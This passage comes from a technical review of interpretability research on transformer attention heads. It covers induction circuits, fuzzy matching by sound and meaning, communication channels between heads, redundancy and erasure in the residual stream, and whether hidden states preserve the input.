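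Kamath and colleagues then intervened on the heads most responsible for carrying "Sally" to the end of the prompt, about 3–10% of all the model's heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' keys at "Sally" but left the values unchanged. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

One feature can have this effect even when the attention score is a sum of several terms, because softmax exponentiates the score. Removing a term of 3 from a position's score cuts its weight relative to competing positions by a factor of about 20.

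Kamath and colleagues saw two terms side by side in a variant of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue". At the second "Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matched the key feature for "token after Mary", as in the standard account. Independently, aunt-or-uncle features matched on both the query and key sides. The mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with aunt-or-uncle, contributed little, which is the condition for leaving them out of the standard account. However, this is only one prompt, and Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification because several other interactions also contributed.

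The method explains individual attention scores, but which position a head attends to depends on how those scores compare. Explaining why a head attended to "Sally" rather than another name also requires looking at the scores of the alternatives, and the method doesn't yet find the important alternatives automatically.

### Matching by sound and meaning

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads of the same model on a broad range of text instead of chosen prompts. One head matched rhymes. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream". The main query-side feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound.

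As in literal induction, the rhyme head's OV circuit read a line break and raised the score of a line break. Only the QK circuit's matching was fuzzy. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, corresponding places in two lists, and kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", but they examined the copying step in detail only for the rhyme head. Induction heads in early layers more often copied after an exact match, while those in the middle layers were fuzzier.

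*Progress on Attention*, an informal, preliminary report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, had already described induction on surnames, on directions and on syllables beginning with C or K. The researchers found these cases by training pairs of query and key features to reproduce a head's attention pattern. With one dimension per feature, they could not reproduce the patterns faithfully using a reasonable number of active features. They suspected that attention needs features with more than one dimension, although their training setup may also have been at fault.

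### Copying a token or copying a word

If heads can match by meaning, they might also copy by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four open models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, for heads that copy this way.

They gave each model a random sequence twice. The first copy ended with a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", and the second stopped after that word's first token. They took one head's output from the position just before that token in the second copy and inserted it into a run where the first copy had entirely different tokens. If this raised the probability of the word's second token, the head had probably carried the whole word, because a head that copies one token at a time would supply only the first. They used a similar test with random tokens to find heads that copy the next token.

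The two rankings had little overlap at the top. Token heads attended to the token they were about to copy, while concept heads attended to the last token of the word. Some heads did both, including one of the three strongest token heads in Llama 2.

Feucht and colleagues tested the token heads and concept heads by replacing the outputs of the highest-ranked heads in each group with their average values. Without the token heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate words and copy lists of English words. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy verbatim. The results for Pythia were less clear.

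When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads, Llama 2 repeated a sentence in slightly different words, and Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. They also moved the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then often translated the Spanish word into Chinese.

The paraphrases suggest that the concept route carries meaning without exact wording. This loses information needed for verbatim copying, but a narrow head isn't necessarily the cause. A vector that the model can express in any language has to leave out much of the wording, however many dimensions the vector has. In the intact model, the token heads supply the wording.

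### Heads and circuits with several jobs

Luger and colleagues found that an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku had three apparently unrelated jobs, whereas a circuit diagram usually gives each head one role. Earlier work had linked this head to measuring the width of a line of text. It attended from one line break to a previous one, from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the tokenizer splits, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs for the three jobs formed separate clusters.

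Another head initially seemed only to select the answer to a multiple-choice question. On ordinary text, it more generally found and repeated content that the model had marked as relevant. Features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

The features that ended up close together had related meanings. Projecting the residual stream into a small head would also bring some features together, but random collisions would be unlikely to group them by meaning. Luger and colleagues checked only a handful of examples and were not fully convinced that the head has only one function.

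A wider survey suggests that attention heads normally mix several kinds of target. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended in passages from four novels. Oskin sorted the attention into twelve kinds of target, such as the previous token or the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and excluded attention sinks, which are tokens that heads attend to when there is nothing useful to fetch. The median head put 23% of its remaining attention on its most common kind of target, and only one head came close to attending to a single kind.

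Some of this mixing depends on how finely one divides the targets. When Oskin merged the twelve targets into four families, 191 heads looked almost purely local. Attention shows where a head reads but not how the model uses the result, and Oskin did not remove any heads to test this.

Similar doubts apply to whole circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a task's circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across examples, and whether it is specific to that task. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each example, they kept the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest attribution scores. They defined a task's circuit as the parts kept for at least half of its examples.

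These circuits were consistent across examples. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the parts in each example's circuit with one attribution method and 78.4% with another. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks, since removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were specific but inconsistent. The difference in accuracy was 29.4 or 26.8 points, and the task circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons in each example's circuit.

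Li and Subramani mention superposition as one possible reason for the overlap. They also suggest that some components do general work that every task needs, and that training may favour reusable parts. Their results are weak evidence about narrow attention heads, because 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP blocks, and one of the three heads was an attention sink. The choice of method also had a large effect, as circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks.

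### What remains of the standard account

None of these results overturns the basic account, in which one head writes a label and a later head uses it to find what to copy. In the scrubbing study, the account needed extra paths into the queries and keys, but the values still came almost entirely from the token at the attended position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier head labeled "Sally", and induction stopped when the later heads could not read that label.

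The testable part of this outline is the dependence between layers, since every attention head finds something and copies something. That dependence fits the failures of one-layer models described earlier. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which presents a minimal benchmark for induction, also shows the circuit forming. In a two-layer model with nine heads per layer, the first layer's heads came to attend to the previous token and the second layer's heads became induction heads, just as the loss dropped.

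The standard account was also never offered as complete. Elhage and colleagues noted that more complex mechanisms were possible, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out. When the Redwood researchers asked some of Olsson's team to guess how much the simple version would explain, their guesses were roughly right. Barez and colleagues still teach the two-head circuit, but add that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with more layers and MLPs.

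The standard account of induction is therefore correct in outline, but it is a poor quantitative model. It does not specify which features a head will match, how many heads will take part, or what else those heads do.

### Is bandwidth the reason?

None of the studies described so far in this section varied the width of the residual stream or the attention heads while holding the rest of the model fixed, so they cannot show that limited bandwidth causes these departures. At least three explanations fit the evidence, and more than one may be true.

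Fuzzy matching may simply predict text better, because exact matches are often too rare to rely on. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied sequences over a vocabulary of five tokens in which each token depends on the previous two. With 25 possible pairs, each occurs only two or three times on average in a sequence of 64 tokens. A model that counted only exact matches would give zero probability to any continuation it had not yet seen after that pair.

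In their construction, the head multiplies an earlier position's weight by e^β for each of the two tokens that matches. With β = 2, a full match has a weight of about 55, a half match about 7.4 and a mismatch 1. If all tokens are equally common, half matches are about eight times as frequent as full ones, so the head gives about 42% of its attention to full matches and 46% to half matches. This resembles smoothing, which older language models used to combine evidence from long and short contexts.

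D'Angelo and colleagues found partial matching in trained models that had enough dimensions. Some were disentangled transformers, in which each label has its own space. An ordinary transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream learned the same mechanism.

They also varied how useful partial matches were. When different pairs of tokens had unrelated continuations and the sequence began with a special start token, trained models attended to exact matches and the start token. Attending to the start token adds the same small probability to every continuation, which is the right correction in that case. When pairs with the same last token had similar continuations, the models also used partial matches, and gave more weight to a match on the last token than to a match on the token before it.

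This is good evidence that partial matching needs no bottleneck. But it covers only matches on some of several tokens, and the toy vocabulary has no rhymes or translations. Oskin found something similar in Mistral-7B on real text. Tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times the usual attention for their distance, and those that followed a two-token match received 3.8 times.

Some of Mistral's heads also selected among earlier occurrences by content. Oskin built a rule that copied the token following the occurrence that 16 of these heads attended to. Adding this rule to a simple text-based forecaster raised its agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Rules that selected an occurrence from the text alone raised agreement by at most about 1.0 point.

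Several heads may compensate for one another. In their work on "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on many heads to stop induction, but on fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention from changing in response. Heads that had not attended to "Sally" apparently began to do so when others stopped.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces attention heads to the training examples that promote them, reports that some induction heads in Pythia models with 160 million parameters became stronger while others weakened. In models with 14 million parameters, the heads mostly changed in the same direction.

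Backup also limits what a scrubbing test can establish. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components whose majority vote determines the outcome. Any majority of them explains the outcome perfectly, so the test would not reveal the others.

**Attention heads may share functions because dimensions are scarce.** Adler's noise calculation gives a reason to divide a large table of stored pairs among many heads, and the one-layer model with 331 million virtual weights showed that crowding can produce useless connections. The evidence in larger models is indirect. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse features to reproduce an attention layer in an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They took this as moderate evidence that models spread one function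 over several heads.

Luger and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, were more cautious in 2026. They still suspected such spreading but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They also explained why a head with several jobs is weaker evidence of crowding than a neuron with several meanings. A head writes in many directions and can use a different one for each job, whereas a neuron writes in only one, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. They did not determine whether the line-width head uses separate directions for its jobs.

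The number of induction heads is equally hard to interpret. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads when tested on random sequences of 128 tokens. Models with a separate copying module had four, and copied better. Training evidently produces fewer induction heads when a separate module can copy, but the extra heads in ordinary models could be backups, specialists for different tokens, or a way to reduce noise.

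*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model in which all the heads in a layer derive their keys and values from one compressed vector. All five of the model's induction heads were in layer 12, and the paper suggests that the shared bottleneck forced them into the same layer. It contrasts this with other models in which Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads across several layers, but those models differ from this one in more than the bottleneck.

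### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results for an experiment that varies only the width, and for tests on existing models:

| Explanation | With wider heads and a wider stream | Within one existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy matching predicts better | Related words still match wherever this helps prediction | Matches become stricter when only exact matches are informative |
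| Heads back each other up | Several heads can still do the same job | After the removal of one head, others attend to its targets |
| Dimensions are scarce | Accidental matches become rarer, and fewer heads may be needed | Unrelated tokens match, and the pairs differ between training runs |

Existing heads also allow some easier tests. If the line-width head's three functions interfere, "776" should sometimes attend to an earlier line break instead of to "1". If several induction heads divide the vocabulary between them, removing one should impair copying for particular tokens. If they instead back each other up, removing one should have little effect on any token until others are removed too.

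Texts in which fuzzy matching gives the wrong answer are the decisive test of whether it is useful smoothing or a result of scarce dimensions. For example, a prompt might pair "aunt" with one random number and "uncle" with another, then ask for the number that goes with "aunt". A model that treats the two words as similar only when this helps should answer correctly. If the tested model mixes them up, and wider models trained on the same text do so less often, scarce dimensions would be the better explanation.

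## Measuring what attention heads send each other

If a head confuses tokens because too few dimensions are available to distinguish them, researchers should be able to find those dimensions and observe what happens as they carry more information. Each head in GPT-2 small can write to at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream. The part of this space that a particular later head reads, usually called a channel, can be much smaller.

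### Finding a channel in the weights

Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score to measure how strongly one head's output feeds into a later head. Let W be the OV matrix of the earlier head, and let R be the matrix through which the later head reads. R is the later head's QK matrix if the message affects where it attends, or its OV matrix if the message affects what it copies. The score is

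C = ‖R W‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is zero if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes to. If the two heads are oriented at random, C² averages exactly 1/d_model, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proved. In GPT-2 small this puts the chance level of C at about 0.036.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found the score too noisy to use on GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that were known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Their remedy was singular value decomposition, which splits a head's matrix into a sum of simpler ones:

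W = s_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + s_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + s_64 u_64 v_64ᵀ

Each term is a component that reads from a single direction, v, and writes to a single direction, u, with strength s. The researchers then calculated a composition score for each component.

Scoring components separately makes a one-dimensional message easier to detect. Suppose both heads use their 64 directions equally, one of the writer's directions coincides with one of the reader's, and all the others overlap only as much as random directions do. The score for the whole head is then about 0.039, hardly above chance, because the message almost disappears in the average over 64 × 64 pairs of directions. The score for the component that carries the message is √(1/64), or 0.125.

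### A signal for "first" or "second"

Merullo and colleagues began with a circuit that other researchers had traced. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" occurs twice. Four inhibition heads use this information to steer a later mover head away from "John", and the mover head copies "Mary".

In each inhibition head, one or two of the 64 components had much higher scores with the mover head than the rest. In one head, the top component's score was five standard deviations above the average. The mover head's preference for the correct name, measured as its attention on "Mary" minus its attention on "John", averaged about 0.7 in the intact model. Deleting the top component from a single inhibition head usually reduced this preference by 7–14%, although doing so in one of the four heads had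 little effect.

When the researchers kept only the top-scoring component of each inhibition head, the preference was still about 0.3. When they instead kept the component with the largest singular value, the direction a head writes to most strongly, the preference fell to 0.04. The size of a head's output is therefore a poor guide to what a particular later head uses.

Merullo and colleagues tested what the channel carries by replacing an inhibition head's entire output with a point along the component's output direction. Moving the point one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, whatever the names were. The signal therefore encodes a name's position in the sentence, not its identity.

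Changing activity within a subspace can act through pathways the model does not normally use, so they also swapped the signals between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the two names and switched the model's answer in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimized for this purpose reached 111.5% and 45.1%.

The same method found no narrow channel in the standard induction circuit. No component of the previous-token head stood out in its scores with an induction head's keys. This is understandable, because one dimension is enough to encode "first or second", but the previous-token head's label has to distinguish thousands of possible tokens. Results about one-dimensional channels therefore don't carry over to induction.

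### Crowding in a three-dimensional space

A sentence with two names places little load on a channel, so Merullo and colleagues invented the Laundry List task to increase it. A prompt names several things to buy, such as a plate, a pear, a pen and a textbook. It then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. The researchers wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and the model was biased towards the last item in the original list.

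Adjusting one inhibition component could direct the mover head only to the first or last item, so the researchers adjusted three together. They tried every combination of 21 values per component, or 9,261 points in a three-dimensional space, and recorded which item the mover head attended to most. The space was divided by position in the list, with one area for the first item, another for the last and a wedge for each item between. Each item added to the list added a wedge, and at around nine or ten items the wedges became small and began to break up.

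The main intervention set the three components to a point in the region for the correct item's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three items. With eight items it rose to about 51%, a level the unmodified model reached only with four. The gains were smaller for the longest lists.

This is unusually direct evidence linking a particular channel to errors in a model's behaviour. The researchers located the channel in the weights, mapped what it encodes, and changed the model's answers by changing its signal. They interpret the results as evidence of a capacity limit, but the intervention supports only part of that interpretation.

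The intervention used the position of the correct answer, which the model has to work out for itself. With three items, supplying the right signal cut the error rate from 36% to 14%. The corrected errors had occurred because the inhibition heads wrote the wrong signal into a channel that could have carried the right one. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model cannot move around the space well enough on its own. Crowding is a more plausible explanation for the errors that remained with eight items, but the mover head may also have failed for other reasons, such as having more items to choose from.

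Three dimensions can also separate more items than the map suggests. Twenty directions in three-dimensional space can all be at least 47 degrees apart. If the query for an item points the same way as its key and all vectors have length one, the correct item scores 1 and its nearest competitor about 0.68. Larger weights can widen that gap. The wedges became crowded because of how GPT-2 arranges positions, which may not be the best arrangement.

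The researchers also chose the number of dimensions, three, rather than measuring it in the model. They left out one inhibition head because it had the least effect and because three dimensions are easier to plot. They did not train a model with a wider channel to see whether it could handle longer lists.

The study is from 2024, and its main model, GPT-2 small, has only 124 million parameters. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as lists grew, but more slowly. Pythia-6.9B did well on lists of up to about ten items. The researchers did not test whether the larger models use the same mechanism as GPT-2 small, and they expect greater capacity to help.

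### Which signals cause one head to attend

Composition scores describe what one head could send another on any text. In 2025, Franco and Crovella introduced attention-causal communication (ACC), which identifies the signals that made a head attend to a particular token in a particular prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents an extended version, ACC++.

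The method starts by decomposing the QK matrix of the head that is attending. Up to a constant, its score for attending from position i to position j is

score(i, j) = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

where u_k and v_k are paired directions for the query and the key, and σ_k is their strength. Since x_i is a sum of what earlier components wrote, each combination of an earlier component and a direction u_k is a possible signal. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, that gives about 9,200 candidates on the query side alone.

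ACC++ estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, then removes candidates in order of importance until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become connections in the circuit, and ACC++ then traces the heads that sent them in the same way. It needs only one run of the model.

The original method selected components and directions separately and replaced softmax with a linear approximation, so it included many unneeded connections. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the average circuit shrank from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. In tests on three tasks, most of the signals used a single direction of the receiving head.

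That last result is weaker evidence for very narrow channels than it seems, because it follows partly from the method. Each candidate has one dimension by definition, and the search stops once it has removed enough to disrupt the attention. More importantly, a head's message at a given position is a single vector on any one prompt, so the number of dimensions a channel uses depends on how much that vector varies between prompts.

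Franco and colleagues did find such variation in GPT-2 small, where the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. The mover head that Merullo and colleagues studied was in both groups, but the signals it received in one group pointed in a partly opposite direction to those in the other. When the correct name came second, the automatically generated description of the signal was "second item in a parallel pair". This fits the finding that opposite ends of a line stand for the first and second name.

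mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components for sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals were specific to one language. The channels therefore carry more than a name's position. A circuit diagram that shows only which heads are connected would omit these differences.

Many signals remain hard to interpret. A language model judged whether short descriptions of the signals fitted new examples, and the descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so its circuits can be incomplete wherever MLPs perform much of the computation.

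### Low-rank matching in larger models

To measure how many dimensions a feature takes up across many prompts, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compared keys that differ in only one respect. Suppose the feature of interest is a category such as fruit. For a query q that asks about fruit, let k⁺ be the key of a fruit and k⁻ the key of something else. The difference

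ΔC = E[q k⁺ᵀ] − E[q k⁻ᵀ]

where E is the average over many examples, cancels whatever the two kinds of key have in common. Singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions that the head uses to match the feature. The researchers count a feature's rank as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the sum of squared singular values.

The first test of the method used small attention heads that had to find, among 16 vectors, the one that matched a query on two features. Heads with enough dimensions for both features kept them apart, and the method recovered each feature's true rank. In heads with too few dimensions, the two features shared dimensions in superposition.

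Heads could retrieve features almost perfectly even when the features were in superposition. With features made of plus and minus ones, the heads were right 99% of the time, even when two features with up to 24 dimensions in total had to share 16 dimensions in the head. With continuous features, heads of 16 dimensions were also right 99% of the time, but heads of 8 dimensions were right only about 85% of the time. The comparison between head sizes isn't a clean test of width, because the smaller heads also received features with fewer dimensions, which are easier to confuse.

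Lee and colleagues then turned to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, which are far larger than GPT-2 small. In Llama, they looked at heads that pick out list items belonging to a requested category. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, took up one dimension. Swapping these five dimensions between two items' keys moved much more attention from one item to the other than swapping five random dimensions did. It did not move all of the attention, so the heads must also use other information.

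The second test resembles the Laundry List task. A prompt describes nine objects in nine boxes, then asks which box holds the jam. Heads can find the right box by the order in which the object was mentioned or by the object's identity. In Llama, information about order usually took up two or three dimensions, and information about identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either kind of information shifted some attention, and swapping both shifted most of it.

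Order therefore takes up about as few dimensions in Llama 3.1-8B as list position does in the study of GPT-2 small. But Llama's heads have 128 dimensions, and order and identity together use only about a tenth of them, so head width alone does not explain why order uses so few. Other features may take up the remaining dimensions, and Lee and colleagues leave open how often superposition occurs in the attention heads of real models.

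The rank did not seem to depend on how many objects the researchers used to measure it. If it does not, longer lists must pack more positions into the same two or three dimensions, which is the condition for crowding. The study did not test whether accuracy falls as a result. Its method also requires researchers to know in advance which feature to look for, so it cannot be used to list everything a head matches.

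### A map of all the connections

Wang extended the composition score to every pair of components in a model, including the 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small. This covers about 630 million possible connections in that model and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B. The scores measure how well the components' weights align, so they show which components could communicate but not whether they do on a given text.

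Very few pairs of heads scored close to chance. For messages that affect a later head's keys in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs scored well above chance and 34% well below. For messages that affect its values, 65% scored well below. In randomly initialized models, only 2–3% of pairs scored well above or well below chance. In Pythia-160M, high scores appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, and low scores mostly between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

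Training therefore separates many pairs of heads more than random directions would be separated. This is expected if unwanted signals do harm, and it means the random-direction estimate of noise is too high for those pairs. Wang does not explain why values are so much more separated than keys.

The map also recovers the main link of the standard induction circuit. For each of GPT-2 small's five best-known induction heads, the same previous-token head in layer 4 scored highest among the heads that could write to its keys. Merullo and colleagues had found no dominant component in that previous-token head. Both results make sense if the label occupies many dimensions, because a broad overlap raises the whole head's score without making any single direction stand out.

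### Copying without the induction heads

Wang kept the strongest 1,051 of 28,512 possible links between heads and used an algorithm to cluster the heads into groups. All five induction heads fell into one group of 30. To test the group's role, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens twice. The intact model's loss was 12.4 nats lower on the second copy. Wang then replaced the outputs of different sets of heads with their averages.

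Removing the five induction heads eliminated 60.8% of the model's copying advantage. Removing all 30 heads eliminated 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The other 25 heads also matter, because removing them alone eliminated 72.9% of the advantage.

Removing the previous-token head alone reduced the advantage by only 1.9%, although it is one of the two essential parts in the standard account. Removing the other 24 heads reduced it by 13.5%, which is not clearly more than chance, because removing one random set of 24 reduced it by 36.1%. Copying mostly failed only when the previous-token head and the other 24 were all removed. The other heads can probably supply the label when the previous-token head is absent.

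The results for larger models show even more redundancy:

| Model | Heads in the group | Copying lost without the five induction heads | Without the whole group | Without equally many heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
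| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the second copy worse than the first. In a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing the group, so the result for that model is uninformative.

In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the five heads that attend most clearly in the induction pattern has hardly any effect. The groups in GPT-2 large and Pythia-2.8B are so big that finding induction inside them is less impressive. Removing the group from GPT-2 large also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model lost much more than its ability to copy.

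These results do not settle whether the extra heads are backups or each carry part of a message too large for a single head. In GPT-2 medium, backup is the more natural explanation, because the model copies almost as well without the five main heads.

### Deleting two dimensions of the stream

Wang also looked for directions in the stream that many heads share, and found ten leading directions by pooling the reading and writing matrices of all the heads with the embedding and unembedding matrices. Wang chose the two of these that carried the most positional information relative to token information, and removed them from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

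This destroyed 82–96% of the copying advantage in six models, whereas removing two random directions destroyed at most 3%. It also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. The table compares Wang's directions with the two along which activations in the middle of the model vary most:

| Model | Wang's directions: copying lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Directions of most variation: copying lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
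|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 nats | 87.4% | 7.0 nats |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

A rise of 1.6 nats cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about a fifth of what it was. A rise of 8.6 nats cuts it by a factor of more than 5,000. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so Pythia-6.9B has lost most of what it learned.

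In the GPT-2 models, Wang's directions are at least more specific to copying than the directions along which activations vary most. In the Pythia models, deleting the directions does too much damage to reveal much about induction in particular. One of the two directions in Pythia-6.9B also lies close to the coordinates with the largest activations (a cosine of 0.84), and earlier research found that removing such coordinates disrupts models in general.

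The experiment also tests whether copying depends on these two dimensions, not how much information they can carry. Copying fails without them, but the copied information may not travel through them. The head might use them to find the right token by its position, then copy the token through other dimensions. To show that the two dimensions are a bottleneck, one would have to show that they are full, for example by showing that adding more information to them causes specific errors.

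### Heads that erase earlier output

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components do memory management, deleting old information to free space in the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear example in a four-layer model with a residual width of 512.

They tracked how much of one component's output was still present later in the stream. If b is the output and a is the stream at some later point, the measure is

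PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

The measure is 1 if a head's output is fully present and 0 if nothing is left in the direction of that output. For one head in the first layer, it stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then wrote in the opposite direction, together removing a median of 90.7% of that head's output.

To check that the six heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the six heads' value inputs. The measure after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, up from 0.12 in the normal run. The six heads therefore read the first head's output and write approximately its negative.

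Erasure causes problems for direct logit attribution, a common way to measure what a component contributes to a prediction. The method multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix, as if the output reached the end of the model unchanged. If later heads erase the output, the method counts an effect that never reaches the prediction. In this model, the apparent contributions of the first head and of the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.702. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent effect.

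Janiak and colleagues also constructed prompts on which the method fails. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution attributes part of that prediction to the early head. But the head's apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so it did not depend on the context. Virtual weights have the same weakness when they describe only the direct path to the output.

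The study covers one head in one small model. The memory-management explanation requires later layers to reuse the freed directions, which the study did not test. The cupboard example suggests another reason for erasure. If the early head's output remained in the stream, it would favour certain words whatever the text was about, so removing it could improve predictions even if no later component used the space.

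*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms* provides some newer evidence from small transformers that sort lists. These models have two layers, each with attention and an MLP.

In this 2026 paper, 12 of the 17 models analysed still sorted correctly when the first layer's attention and MLP outputs were subtracted just before the final prediction, because later components had already used those outputs. Early outputs can therefore become unnecessary, but they may remain in the residual stream without affecting the prediction.

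A broader study suggests that cancellation is routine. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels to the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against that token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, about three quarters of what each layer added to the stream was a fixed linear function of what the layer had received. All the components contributed to this, whereas Janiak and colleagues had found a few heads that erased one particular output.

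Oskin interprets this activity as moving information between layers and keeping the stream organized so that many signals can share it. Signals written early changed the most. One written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Direct logit attribution is therefore likely to be least reliable for early components, even where no head specifically erases their output.

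The same study gives a reason to doubt that the stream is short of space. Oskin's model used only about a quarter of its 768 dimensions, and the same quarter at every depth. Two newly inserted components could send a signal along a randomly chosen direction that no other part of the model was set up to read. With that much unused room, the model should not need to erase old messages to fit new ones, although the unused part might hold weak or rare features that this measurement misses.

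## How much of the input a hidden state keeps

Oskin measured a signal losing nine tenths of its original direction. The model can still have all the information, because later layers may have rewritten the signal in another form. Some researchers argue that the last state determines the entire prompt, while others have found inputs that a model cannot tell apart. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "kept". Information is *distinct* if different inputs produce different states in exact arithmetic. It is *recoverable* if a purpose-built search or decoder can reconstruct the input from the state. It is *readable* if the model's own next head can extract it in one linear step.

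A circuit explanation requires each component to be able to read the information it uses. In the standard induction circuit, the induction head multiplies the residual stream at "sat" by a single matrix, and the result must be enough to identify "cat" as the previous word.

### Different prompts, different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that nothing is lost. It proves that a transformer almost certainly gives any two different prompts different final states at the last token. This property is called injectivity.

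The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual type for generating text, with a finite vocabulary and context. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. The activation functions of all 18 well-known models the researchers checked meet this condition.

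For two prompts s and s′ and weights θ, the proof considers the squared distance between the final states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This function is also real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. For example, if the prompts differ at an earlier token, one can set a head to attend almost entirely to that token and copy it. Training preserves the result because a gradient step cannot map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

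The theorem does not relate the width of the stream to the length of the prompt or guarantee a minimum distance between states. In exact arithmetic, even one number could store a whole book, using five digits for each token. The theorem therefore cannot show that 768 dimensions are enough.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They computed the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and code, and compared all 5 billion pairs. No two states came within their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest states and tried every possible next token after each one. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave 343 billion pairs, and none of them collided.

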